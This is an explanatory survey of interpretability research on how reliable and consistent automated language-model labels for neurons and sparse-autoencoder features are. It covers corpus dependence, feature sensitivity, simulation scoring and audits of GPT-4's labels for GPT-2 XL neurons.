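# Consistency of automated natural-language labels for neurons and features

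## How neurons and features get labels, and what it means for labels to agree

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next word. To learn what one of these numbers stands for, researchers often find the texts that make it large and write down what those texts have in common. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Such a phrase is a label, though papers also call it an explanation, a description or an interpretation. Models contain far too many numbers for people to label by hand, so since 2023 researchers have mostly had other language models write the labels, an approach called automated interpretability.

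An automated label depends on more than the neuron or feature it describes. The label may change if the example texts are different or another model writes it. How serious the change is depends on what counts as agreement between labels.

### Neurons and features

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer holds a vector of numbers, h. One part of the layer, the feed-forward network, multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights W₁ and puts every result through a nonlinear function:

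a = act(h W₁)

A neuron is one entry of *a*. Its value at a token is its activation, and Feldhus and Kopf count the neuron as having fired when that value is positive.

Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a combination of many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many concepts. A short label for such a neuron either leaves out much of what the neuron does or is too vague to be useful.

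The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small separate network, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, set out its standard form. The SAE takes a vector x of the model's internal activity, computes a much longer vector f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x and most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec gives the feature's direction in the model's activity. The SAE that Kim and colleagues examined maps 3,584 numbers to 16,384 features. In SAEs, fewer than 1% of the features are typically above zero on any one input.

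Because there are so many features and few are active at once, each could in principle represent a single concept and so take a short label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) partly support this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They found that labels for features scored clearly higher than labels for neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons at each token. But sparsity does not guarantee that each feature matches a clean concept. Kim and colleagues describe pairs of features that split one concept with no discernible principle, for example by firing on different subsets of mathematical terms. Since the same procedure labels both neurons and features, "unit" can refer to either.

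### From activations to a label

Producing a scored label involves six choices: the corpus, how examples are sampled from it, the prompt, the explainer, the scorer and the scoring method. Paulo and colleagues' procedure is a convenient example because many later studies borrowed from it.

Labeling starts with a *probing corpus*, the texts that researchers run through the model while recording activations. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), points out that every method that relies on activations requires choosing one. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection. In one large SAE, with about 131,000 features, 15% of the features never fired on that text. When the researchers switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%. The corpus therefore determines which units can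 get a label.

A unit may fire on thousands of excerpts, but the explainer, the language model that writes the label, receives only a few of them. Here it received 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. The examples can be the excerpts with the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating excerpts, or some from each band of activation strength. Random sampling gives a new set each time, and each set is called a *draw*.

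The examples then go into a *prompt*. Paulo and colleagues marked the tokens on which the unit fired, listed how strongly it fired on each one after the excerpt, and asked a model, the *explainer*, for a concise description. They also told the explainer not to list possible interpretations, which leaves little room to describe a unit with two unrelated triggers. Their main explainer was Llama 3.1 70b, an open model from Meta, but another team might use a different one.

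A second language model, the *scorer*, tests the label by using it to predict where the unit fires in other excerpts. The *scoring method* determines the form of that prediction. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. In detection, it picks out whole excerpts in which the unit fires. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones on which the unit fires. The same label can get very different scores from different methods. One that began "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, where random guessing gives about 0.5.

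Some recent systems replace the single request with a loop. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing labels and tests them with prompts written for the purpose. The paper reports better labels than a single request produces. The loop adds further choices, such as which competing labels to try and when to stop.

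### Four ways for labels to agree

A hypothetical unit fires only on the word "stop" directly after "don't" or "can't". (The research group EleutherAI used a nearly identical example in a July 2024 blog post, with "won't" in place of "can't", and credited it to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).) Three runs of the labelling procedure return three labels: "the word stop", "negated commands" and "urging someone to continue". A scorer then applies each label to six excerpts.

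| Excerpt | Unit fires | "the word stop" | "negated commands" | "urging someone to continue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now, you're nearly there | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I can't stop laughing | yes | yes | no | no |
| The bus stop has moved | no | yes | no | no |
| Don't touch the stove | no | no | yes | no |
| Keep going, one more mile | no | no | no | yes |
| It rained on Tuesday | no | no | no | no |
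| Correct out of six | | 5 | 4 | 4 |

**Wording.** The three labels have no words in common, so they disagree completely in wording. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels repeat exactly. They took five features from each layer of the small model GPT-2 and generated five labels for each feature, each from a new random sample of its activating examples. One common prompting method gave identical labels 12.2% of the time, and another 0.0%. A restricted formal language, in which a label looks more like a search pattern than a sentence, gave identical labels 33.6% of the time.

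Exact repetition is a strict test, particularly for the method that scored zero, because its labels had a median length of 139 characters and so could differ in many ways. The test would also count "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" as a failure, though Boggust and colleagues found those labels on two features that both fire on the token "Advertisement". A looser test turns each label into a vector and measures the angle between the vectors (cosine similarity), so that paraphrases score as similar. But "the word stop" and "the word stop after don't" would probably score as similar too, even though the second is more specific.

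**Labels can agree in the texts they pick out.** Whether they do depends on the collection of texts being used. Suppose the probing corpus consists of weather reports and the cheers of spectators at a marathon, and every cheer is some version of "don't stop". All three labels then select exactly the same excerpts, though their wording still differs. If the texts about the stove and the bus stop are added, the labels no longer all select the same excerpts.

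People can also interpret identical labels differently. "The word stop" may or may not cover "stopped", and two scorers could reasonably disagree. In a user study by Boggust and colleagues, one participant took a label about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" to mean any time in the evening, and wrote test phrases without the "p.m." required to activate the feature.

EleutherAI treated a label as a classifier of texts, so this comparison can use two standard measures. Recall is the share of the unit's activating excerpts that the label matches, and precision is the share of the label's matching excerpts that activate the unit. In the table, "the word stop" has a recall of 2 out of 2 and a precision of 2 out of 3, while "negated commands" has 1 out of 2 on both. The gap between the two measures can be larger in real cases. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a feature whose explanation,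 built from token patterns instead of sentences, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The feature almost always fired when the explanation predicted it would, but the explanation missed nearly half of the firings.

Equal scores are weak evidence that two labels mean the same thing. "Negated commands" and "urging someone to continue" both score four out of six, yet of the three excerpts that fit either label, only one fits both. One label can also get two different scores. Replacing the bus stop excerpt with a second sentence about rain raises the score for "the word stop" from five out of six to six, although neither the unit nor the label has changed. Random sampling routinely has a similar effect. Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so the non-activating excerpts in a random sample will seldom contain the one word that would show a label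 to be too broad.

The ranking of labels can change between runs even when their average score doesn't. For example, the labels for the "stop" unit and two other invented units, one for years and one for legal clauses, might score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 in a first run, then 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80 in a second run on new excerpts. The average is the same and no score has changed by more than 0.04, but the order is reversed, so anyone who keeps only the best unit now keeps a different one. A stricter scorer that took 0.2 off every label would change all the scores without changing the ranking. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings of real features were unstable even though average scores were steady and the labels' wording stayed similar by two automatic measures.

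### Agreement and accuracy

None of these four comparisons establishes that a label is true. If the explainer's examples all come from the marathon, two different explainers may well both write "urging someone to continue", and both would be wrong about "I can't stop laughing". Here they make the same error because they saw similar examples, but they could also do so because similar training data taught them the same habits of description.

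Kim and colleagues rely on agreement because learned features have no known correct labels. They compare the labels of three explainers, much as social scientists compare the judgements of several people who code the same interviews, and treat consensus as a proxy for reliability. They warn that the consensus "may reflect shared biases", so they add three kinds of score as a second check. This check is not fully independent, because two of the three scores come from Llama 3.1 70B, which is also one of the explainers. They argue that the scorer should show little preference for its own labels because it only classifies excerpts and never grades a label's quality directly. This probably helps, but it does not address errors that the explainer and scorer share.

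Labels can also disagree without either being wrong. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that got one label from its strongest activating examples and another from examples across the whole range of strength. The first label described buffers, things that separate or shield. The second covered buffers and zones, as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first, narrower label fairly describes the feature at its strongest but leaves out some of what activates it more weakly. On test excerpts from the whole range, it scored 0.74 on detection, while the broader label scored 0.93. If a unit is polysemantic, two explainers may each correctly describe a different half of it. Their labels would score poorly on any measure of agreement, even though it would be better to keep both.

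People who use labels depend on different kinds of agreement. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, pairs labels and scores with activating examples and lets visitors search the labels. A visitor searching for negation may find the "stop" unit if its label is "negated commands" but miss it if its label is "the word stop". Researchers who steer a model by turning chosen features up or down will pick different features if the ranking shifts. Those who compare SAE designs by average score need the difference in averages to come from the designs, not from the corpus or the draw.

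## The same BERT neurons read on different text collections

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron could share one obvious pattern in one collection of texts and a different obvious pattern in another. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different collections as "entirely unrelated", a much larger disagreement than one between a narrow label and a broad one. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion because the neuron seems to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex.

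The same effect appeared for linear combinations of neurons, which multiply each neuron's activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. This matters for SAEs because a feature's activation also starts as a weighted sum. Training for sparsity may make features less prone to the illusion than arbitrary combinations are, but the BERT result gives no reason to assume that they are free of it.

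### Why the top sentences form a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's internal space and to the narrow range of possible English sentences that common text corpora cover. To see how these combine, suppose a model represents each sentence by two numbers, x and y, and a unit outputs their sum.

| Corpus | Kind of sentence | x | y | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
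| Question site | Cooking questions | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Question site | Travel questions | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Novels | Farewells | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Novels | Descriptions of weather | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If each corpus has a few dozen sentences of each kind, the top ten sentences from the question site are all cooking questions and the top ten from the novels are all farewells. The labels "cooking questions" and "saying goodbye" each fit all ten of their examples, but neither describes x + y.

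A pattern appears because sentences on similar subjects get similar numbers. The sentences that score highest on almost any weighted sum of those numbers will tend to be close together and have something in common. A unit with arbitrary weights could therefore be easy to label, so ease of labelling is poor evidence that a unit has a simple meaning.

The corpus determines which pattern appears. The question site contains no farewells, so its text can't show that "cooking questions" is wrong. A label like this should recur in new samples from the question site and disappear in samples from novels. Some units may track one concept everywhere, and their labels should stay the same across corpora. But a single corpus can't distinguish these units from the others, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a proposed meaning on several datasets. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives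 the same advice.

Some newer labelling systems use more than one corpus. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, takes strongly activating text from both chatbot conversations and web pages. Pooling corpora can help, depending on how the examples are chosen. If someone merged the question site with the novels and took the ten strongest sentences overall, they would get ten farewells and no cooking questions. A separate list for each corpus would keep both patterns.

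### From human readers to language-model explainers

People wrote the labels in the BERT study, but the result also applies to language-model explainers because the problem starts when the examples are chosen, before anyone reads them. van der Ben and colleagues gave two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the same ten highest-activating sequences for each feature. If all ten were cooking questions, a more capable explainer would only describe cooking questions better. Adding sequences with weaker activations might include some travel questions and broaden the label, but it still wouldn't include a farewell.

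Moving from a question site to novels changes subject, style and vocabulary at once. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, held meaning fixed and changed only the form of the text. The study uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss.

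The features came from SAEs for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and the labels from Neuronpedia. Karne kept the features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and discarded those whose labels described the form of the text instead of its content. Karne then tested whether each remaining feature also fired on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature did not fire.

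| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

Claude Sonnet labeled one feature in layer 40 "Olympic athletes", and Gemini Flash Lite labeled it "Olympic athletes and comebacks". The feature fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in Latin letters, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions contain the same words in the same order, so a difference in meaning can't explain the miss. Karne suspects the training data is the cause, since Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four forms on the web. A manual check of some of the features that missed found that their labels were largely accurate for their top examples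 but didn't indicate where the features would stop responding.

The selection of features partly explains the gap between Serbian and the other two languages, because every feature had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. Karne therefore treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. The study also checks features only at each sentence's last token, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss.

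Another limitation is that the study tests labels less directly than its title suggests. The miss rate depends only on whether a feature fires. The study used the labels to choose which features to include, but skipping that step made no significant difference to the results. The two labellers' nearly identical ratios of Cyrillic to Latin misses in layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36) are therefore unsurprising, and they are little evidence of the quality of either set of labels. The study does establish that many features respond unevenly to the same content, which no one would expect from a label of two or three words.

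### Testing a feature without its label

When a unit does not fire on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", and not on the word "coffee" alone. A label that mentioned those phrases would be better. For other features there may be no better label, because the feature fires on some texts of a kind but not on others for no apparent reason.

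Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to measure the second problem without labels, to separate it from the first. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts on which it fired, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger ones. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write new texts that shared whatever the excerpts had in common. For example, one feature fired on the word "resource" in excerpts about programming, such as a question about JavaScript's resource folder, and one of the new texts asked how to configure the resource directory of a Python application. A feature's sensitivity is the share of its ten new texts on which it fires.

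In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini an automated label for the feature as well as the examples. The new texts were then less likely to activate the feature than when the model saw only the examples, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and dropped those that fired too rarely or often failed to fire on their own shortened excerpts, which left 2,061. Most of these scored well. Of the 1,347 whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The paper describes this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, though 82 out of 1,347 is about 6%. The share among all features is hard to guess because the filters removed nearly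 four fifths of the sample.

Label scores rarely expose a feature with low sensitivity, because random non-activating excerpts seldom include close matches.

GPT-4.1-mini may have written texts that didn't really match. To check this, the researchers took only features with high label scores and showed human judges each feature's real excerpts next to one further text, without revealing where that text came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of excerpts that did activate it. They rated just one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

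This is good evidence that most failures were not careless imitations, but it can't rule out patterns that people overlook. A feature might depend on punctuation or on a word several places back, in which case an exact label would exist but nobody had written it. Eight features had high label scores but never fired on a generated text. For three of them, the reason may be that the new texts opened with the words meant to activate the feature.

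### Sensitivity in wider dictionaries

Researchers build wider SAEs, with more features, to capture finer distinctions. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Wider SAEs also did worse in all seven designs they compared. The filters removed 51% of features in the narrower group and 79% in the wider one, so the averages describe rather differently selected features. However, the trend held with other cutoffs and after adjusting for how often features fire.

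Part of the cause may be feature absorption. Once an SAE has a separate feature for algebra, a broader mathematics feature can stop firing on algebra, because training rewards the SAE for using fewer features at a time. Someone who read only the broader feature's examples would still label it "mathematics".

Drops in sensitivity that seem to come from greater width may sometimes come from a larger k, the number of top-ranked features that a TopK SAE keeps at each token. Researchers often raise k and the width together. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k, and tested whether features kept firing when a text was paraphrased. For the features they classed as rare, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Width made almost no difference,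 with averages between 0.570 and 0.589.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to many rare features ranking only just above the cutoff for being active. A small change of wording lets other features overtake them, and they drop out even if the model's internal activity has hardly changed. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. They then changed the training so that active features would keep their rank under paraphrase, which raised the sensitivity of rare features by almost nine percentage points. So at least some misses come from how the SAE selects features and would occur no matter how good the label was.

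The two studies disagree about the effect of letting more features fire at once. Tian and colleagues found that it raised average sensitivity at a fixed width. The difference could come from the SAEs or from the choice of features. Huang and colleagues' widest SAE had 12,288 features, and their "rare" features fire on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, whereas most of the features that Paulo and colleagues labelled fire on less than 0.1% of text. Neither study is enough to establish how a typical feature in a very wide SAE behaves.

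Changing one word in a sentence can change which features are most active. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) mostly studies deliberate attacks, but it also includes a test in which GPT-4.1-mini replaced a single word with a synonym. Across five SAEs, the list of a sentence's most active features kept only 66% to 73% of its members. But when Li and colleagues tracked a few selected features individually, none switched on or off.

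These results are compatible because the selected features had the highest or lowest activations on the original sentence, and those are the hardest to flip. The turnover presumably happens among the features in between, which would fit Huang and colleagues' account. Replacing a word with a synonym therefore probably won't affect a feature's strongest examples, but a list of labels for every feature active in a sentence is much less repeatable.

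### Wrong label or different role

When a neuron's label changes with the corpus, one interpretation is that the labels were wrong. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* concludes from the BERT study that none of the concepts found in single datasets reflects what the neuron encodes. This is clearly right for the invented unit that adds x and y, although its true description would be hard to put into words.

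The other interpretation is that the neuron functions differently on different text, so both labels may be correct for the text they were based on. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) compares language models with brains, in which the same regions take part in different tasks while the relationships between their activity change. It examines whether changing the task while keeping the facts the same affects which facts a model's components respond to and how their outputs influence later components.

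A unit could fire on the same thing everywhere while its effect on the rest of the model varied. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises this possibility for features that fire reliably when a model has to copy something from its prompt. Removing such a feature might shift the model's predictions towards different words, depending on how the prompt is built or what the model is copying. The label "copying" would then correctly describe when the feature fires but omit most of what it does.

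To tell the two readings apart, a researcher could start by varying the concept and the style of the corpus independently. For the unit labeled "cooking questions" and "saying goodbye", this would mean writing farewells in the style of a question site and cooking scenes in the style of a novel, along with texts about other things in both styles. If one new description predicted the unit's firing across all of these texts, the original labels were wrong, or at best incomplete. If no single description did better than the two labels together, the unit probably responds to two separate concepts. Each text would need several paraphrases, so that a feature near its cutoff isn't mistaken for one that responds to something different.

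This would settle what the unit responds to, but not how it affects the model's predictions. To test that, the researcher could set the unit's activation to zero while the model reads a cooking question and again while it reads a farewell, and record which next-word predictions change. Similar changes in both texts would suggest that the unit has one role, and different changes would suggest two. The comparison needs a control, because zeroing almost any unit while the model reads a farewell is likely to affect predictions of words typical of farewells. The researcher could zero other units with similar activations on the same texts to measure how much difference to expect from the texts alone. Only a clearly larger difference would be evidence that the unit has two roles.

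## GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons, scored by simulation

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI released a label for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons.

Each label came with a simulation score. Researchers still use simulation, which was one of four scoring methods that van der Ben and colleagues compared in 2026. With scores, people can sort labels they don't have time to read, but the scores depend heavily on the texts used in the test.

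### How GPT-4 wrote and tested a label

The team ran GPT-2 XL on many 64-token sequences and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the sequences with the strongest activations, pairing each token with its activation. The prompt also contained instructions and a few worked examples. GPT-4 replied with a short phrase. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one, for a neuron that fires on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment". The team also tried showing GPT-4 random sequences, but according to Atkinson and Feucht, those with the strongest activations worked better.

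Later papers disagree about the details. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) and *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) both report five sequences per neuron, whereas Atkinson and Feucht report twenty. The papers also disagree about whether GPT-4 was tested on new sequences, which matters more because a label that merely listed its own examples would do very well on those texts and badly on others. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, GPT-4 made its predictions on the same sequences it had used to write the label. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, it made them on five to ten new ones. The second account is almost certainly right, since several other papers also describe the test texts as new.

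To test a label, the team gave it to GPT-4 in a separate call, along with new text but no activations. GPT-4 had to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The calculation uses the probabilities that the scorer assigns to possible answers, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4, so in 2023 outsiders couldn't check the published scores with the same model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), which tried other prompts on the same neurons, had to use GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the scorer instead.

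### The correlation formula

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations, a₁ to aₙ, and the predicted ones, s₁ to sₙ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of the two lists. A score of 1 means the predictions and the true activations have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Suppose a text has five tokens with true activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 9, 1 and 0. Both lists average 2.

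| Token | True a | Predicted s | a − 2 | s − 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The products add up to 52. The squares of the fourth column add up to 48 and those of the fifth to 62, so r = 52 / √(48 × 62), or about 0.95.

The third token contributes 42 of the 52, which is typical. A scorer that predicted 0 in place of the 2 and got the other four tokens right would score 0.97, while one that predicted 0 in place of the 8 and got the other four right would score zero. Halving every prediction would leave r unchanged, because r doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. In effect, r measures whether the scorer puts the strongest responses in the right places.

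A correlation with activations leaves open whether the differences matter to the model. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how far its next-word probabilities moved:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is the average distance between the model's normal next-word probabilities and its probabilities when the predicted activations replace the real ones. The distance is measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. D(average) is the same distance when the neuron always outputs its average value. A label scores 1 if using the predicted activations changes nothing, and 0 if they do no better than the average value. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard, but it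 takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute. The team also checked that people preferred higher-scoring labels, because a label could in theory help GPT-4 make predictions in a way that a human reader couldn't follow.

### What the labels scored

OpenAI wrote that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly and that just over 1,000 neurons had a label scoring at least 0.8. A later count found about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. The average score was 0.147 in layer 10, which the team used for comparisons. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team labelled larger models.

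One possible reason is that many neurons are polysemantic and have no accurate short label. To test this, the team looked for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the weights so that the direction's activations better fit GPT-4's predictions, and then repeated the last two steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. This suggests that neurons were a poor choice of unit, an idea that later work on SAEs developed much further. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team optimized the directions to score well, and the BERT study had already found that even arbitrary combinations of neurons can appear to have a simple meaning.

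These are "top-and-random" scores, from test sets that mix a neuron's strongest excerpts with random ones. Scores on random excerpts alone were lower, and they are hard to measure for a unit that rarely fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. If the test consisted of ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each, the feature would have about a 94% chance of never firing. Every true activation would then be zero, which would make the formula's denominator zero and the score undefined.

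Adding the strongest excerpts solves this problem but narrows what the score measures. OpenAI interpreted a score of 0.8 to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a much weaker claim than accounting for most of its behaviour overall.

The team also paid contractors to write labels, and these were better than GPT-4's. Average scores for model-written labels rose, though, as the team used more capable models to write them. People were also better than GPT-4 at predicting activations from a label, so some good labels may have scored low because GPT-4 applied them badly.

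Revising the labels raised their scores. The team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own label, ran them through GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-4 rewrite the label based on the activations. For a neuron labelled "sad events", GPT-4 might write one sentence about a funeral and another about a lost football match. If only the first activated the neuron, GPT-4 could narrow the label to "death". This is the only part of the procedure designed to find texts on which the label fails.

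Anyone who recomputes the activations today will get slightly different numbers, because OpenAI ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different nonlinear function from the original. OpenAI reported this in a notice it added to its code in August 2023, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. For GPT-2 Small, it reported that half of the activations were off by less than 0.01 and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. Errors of this size probably have little effect on which excerpts rank highest, but they could change the sign of an activation near zero.

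### Why a label that is too broad can score well

The invented "stop" unit resembles a real neuron in GPT-2 XL that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Leo Gao, a member of the team, found this neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's labels were often too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, of which Gao is the first author, discussed the neuron again a year later. A label that covers every instance of "stop" gets a high score for it, although the neuron does not fire on most of them.

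For example, the neuron might have an activation of 10 on two tokens in a 20-token test set and 0 on the other 18. Given the label "stop", the scorer would predict 10 wherever that word appears and 0 everywhere else.

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" (true 10, predicted 10) | 2 | 2 |
| "stop" elsewhere (true 0, predicted 10) | 0 | 2 |
| Other words (true 0, predicted 0) | 18 | 16 |
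| Score | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the first test set, the predictions are perfect. In the second, the true activations average 1 and the predictions average 2. The products of the deviations add up to 160, and the two sums of squares are 180 and 320, so r = 160 / √(180 × 320) = 0.67. The label "stop after don't or can't" would score 1.00 on both test sets, so replacing the worse label with it would raise the score only on the second.

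*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes simulation as depending too much on recall and too little on precision. This imbalance comes from the test texts rather than the formula. When a neuron and a label are both all-or-nothing and both apply to few tokens, r is approximately √(precision × recall), so halving either one lowers r by the same amount. But the strongest excerpts always contain something that the neuron fires on, so a label that misses it loses points. The excerpts may not contain a "stop" that the neuron doesn't fire on, so a label that is too broad may not lose any.

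Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calculate how rarely such an excerpt appears in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The label has a precision of 0.50 if a test gives both years equal weight. The test set has five of the neuron's strongest excerpts and five random ones. If a fraction p of the excerpts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If p is 0.001, the chance is about 0.5%, so the label would get a perfect score on about 199 of 200 test sets, provided that the strongest excerpts don't mention 2001 either.

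Repeating the test with new random excerpts would nearly always produce the same score. This consistency would be misleading, because a score can be stable simply because every test set lacks the same kind of text.

### An audit of the highest-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues then tested real labels on texts chosen to expose both kinds of error. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, so the audit covers only GPT-4's highest-scoring labels.

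To look for false positives, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and to write a sentence around each one. For "color-related words", the sentences would mention violet, pink or magenta. If the label is right, the neuron should fire on all of these words. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

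Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. On average, neurons stayed inactive on more than a third of the words that fitted their labels, and half of the words that activated them didn't fit. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels carry information about their neurons, but they are much less accurate than scores of 0.8 and above would suggest.

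The errors were often systematic. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It tended to miss days that didn't follow the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed it. A label about words that follow "on" would probably have been closer. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to "drastic", "major" and "enormous" as to "negligible" and "tiny". The researchers looked through 100 labels with false negatives and found at least six whose neurons also fired on the opposite of the labelled concept.

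In most of the false negatives, the neuron fired on a coherent group of words unrelated to the labelled group, as a polysemantic neuron would. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for all other labels, perhaps because it is clearer which words they cover.

The seriousness of these errors depends partly on what counts as firing. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. A neuron labelled "days of the week" might respond strongly to days and faintly to many other things, and each faint response would count as a false negative. The recall of 0.50 also depends on how many sentences of each type the researchers included, so it doesn't estimate recall on ordinary text.

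Low precision is harder to attribute to the choice of threshold, because a stricter threshold would count fewer activations as firing, and precision could only fall or stay the same. Even with the most generous threshold, the neurons failed to respond to more than a third of the words that their labels covered. The simulation test could easily miss this, for the same reason that it misses the fault in "year 2000 and 2001".

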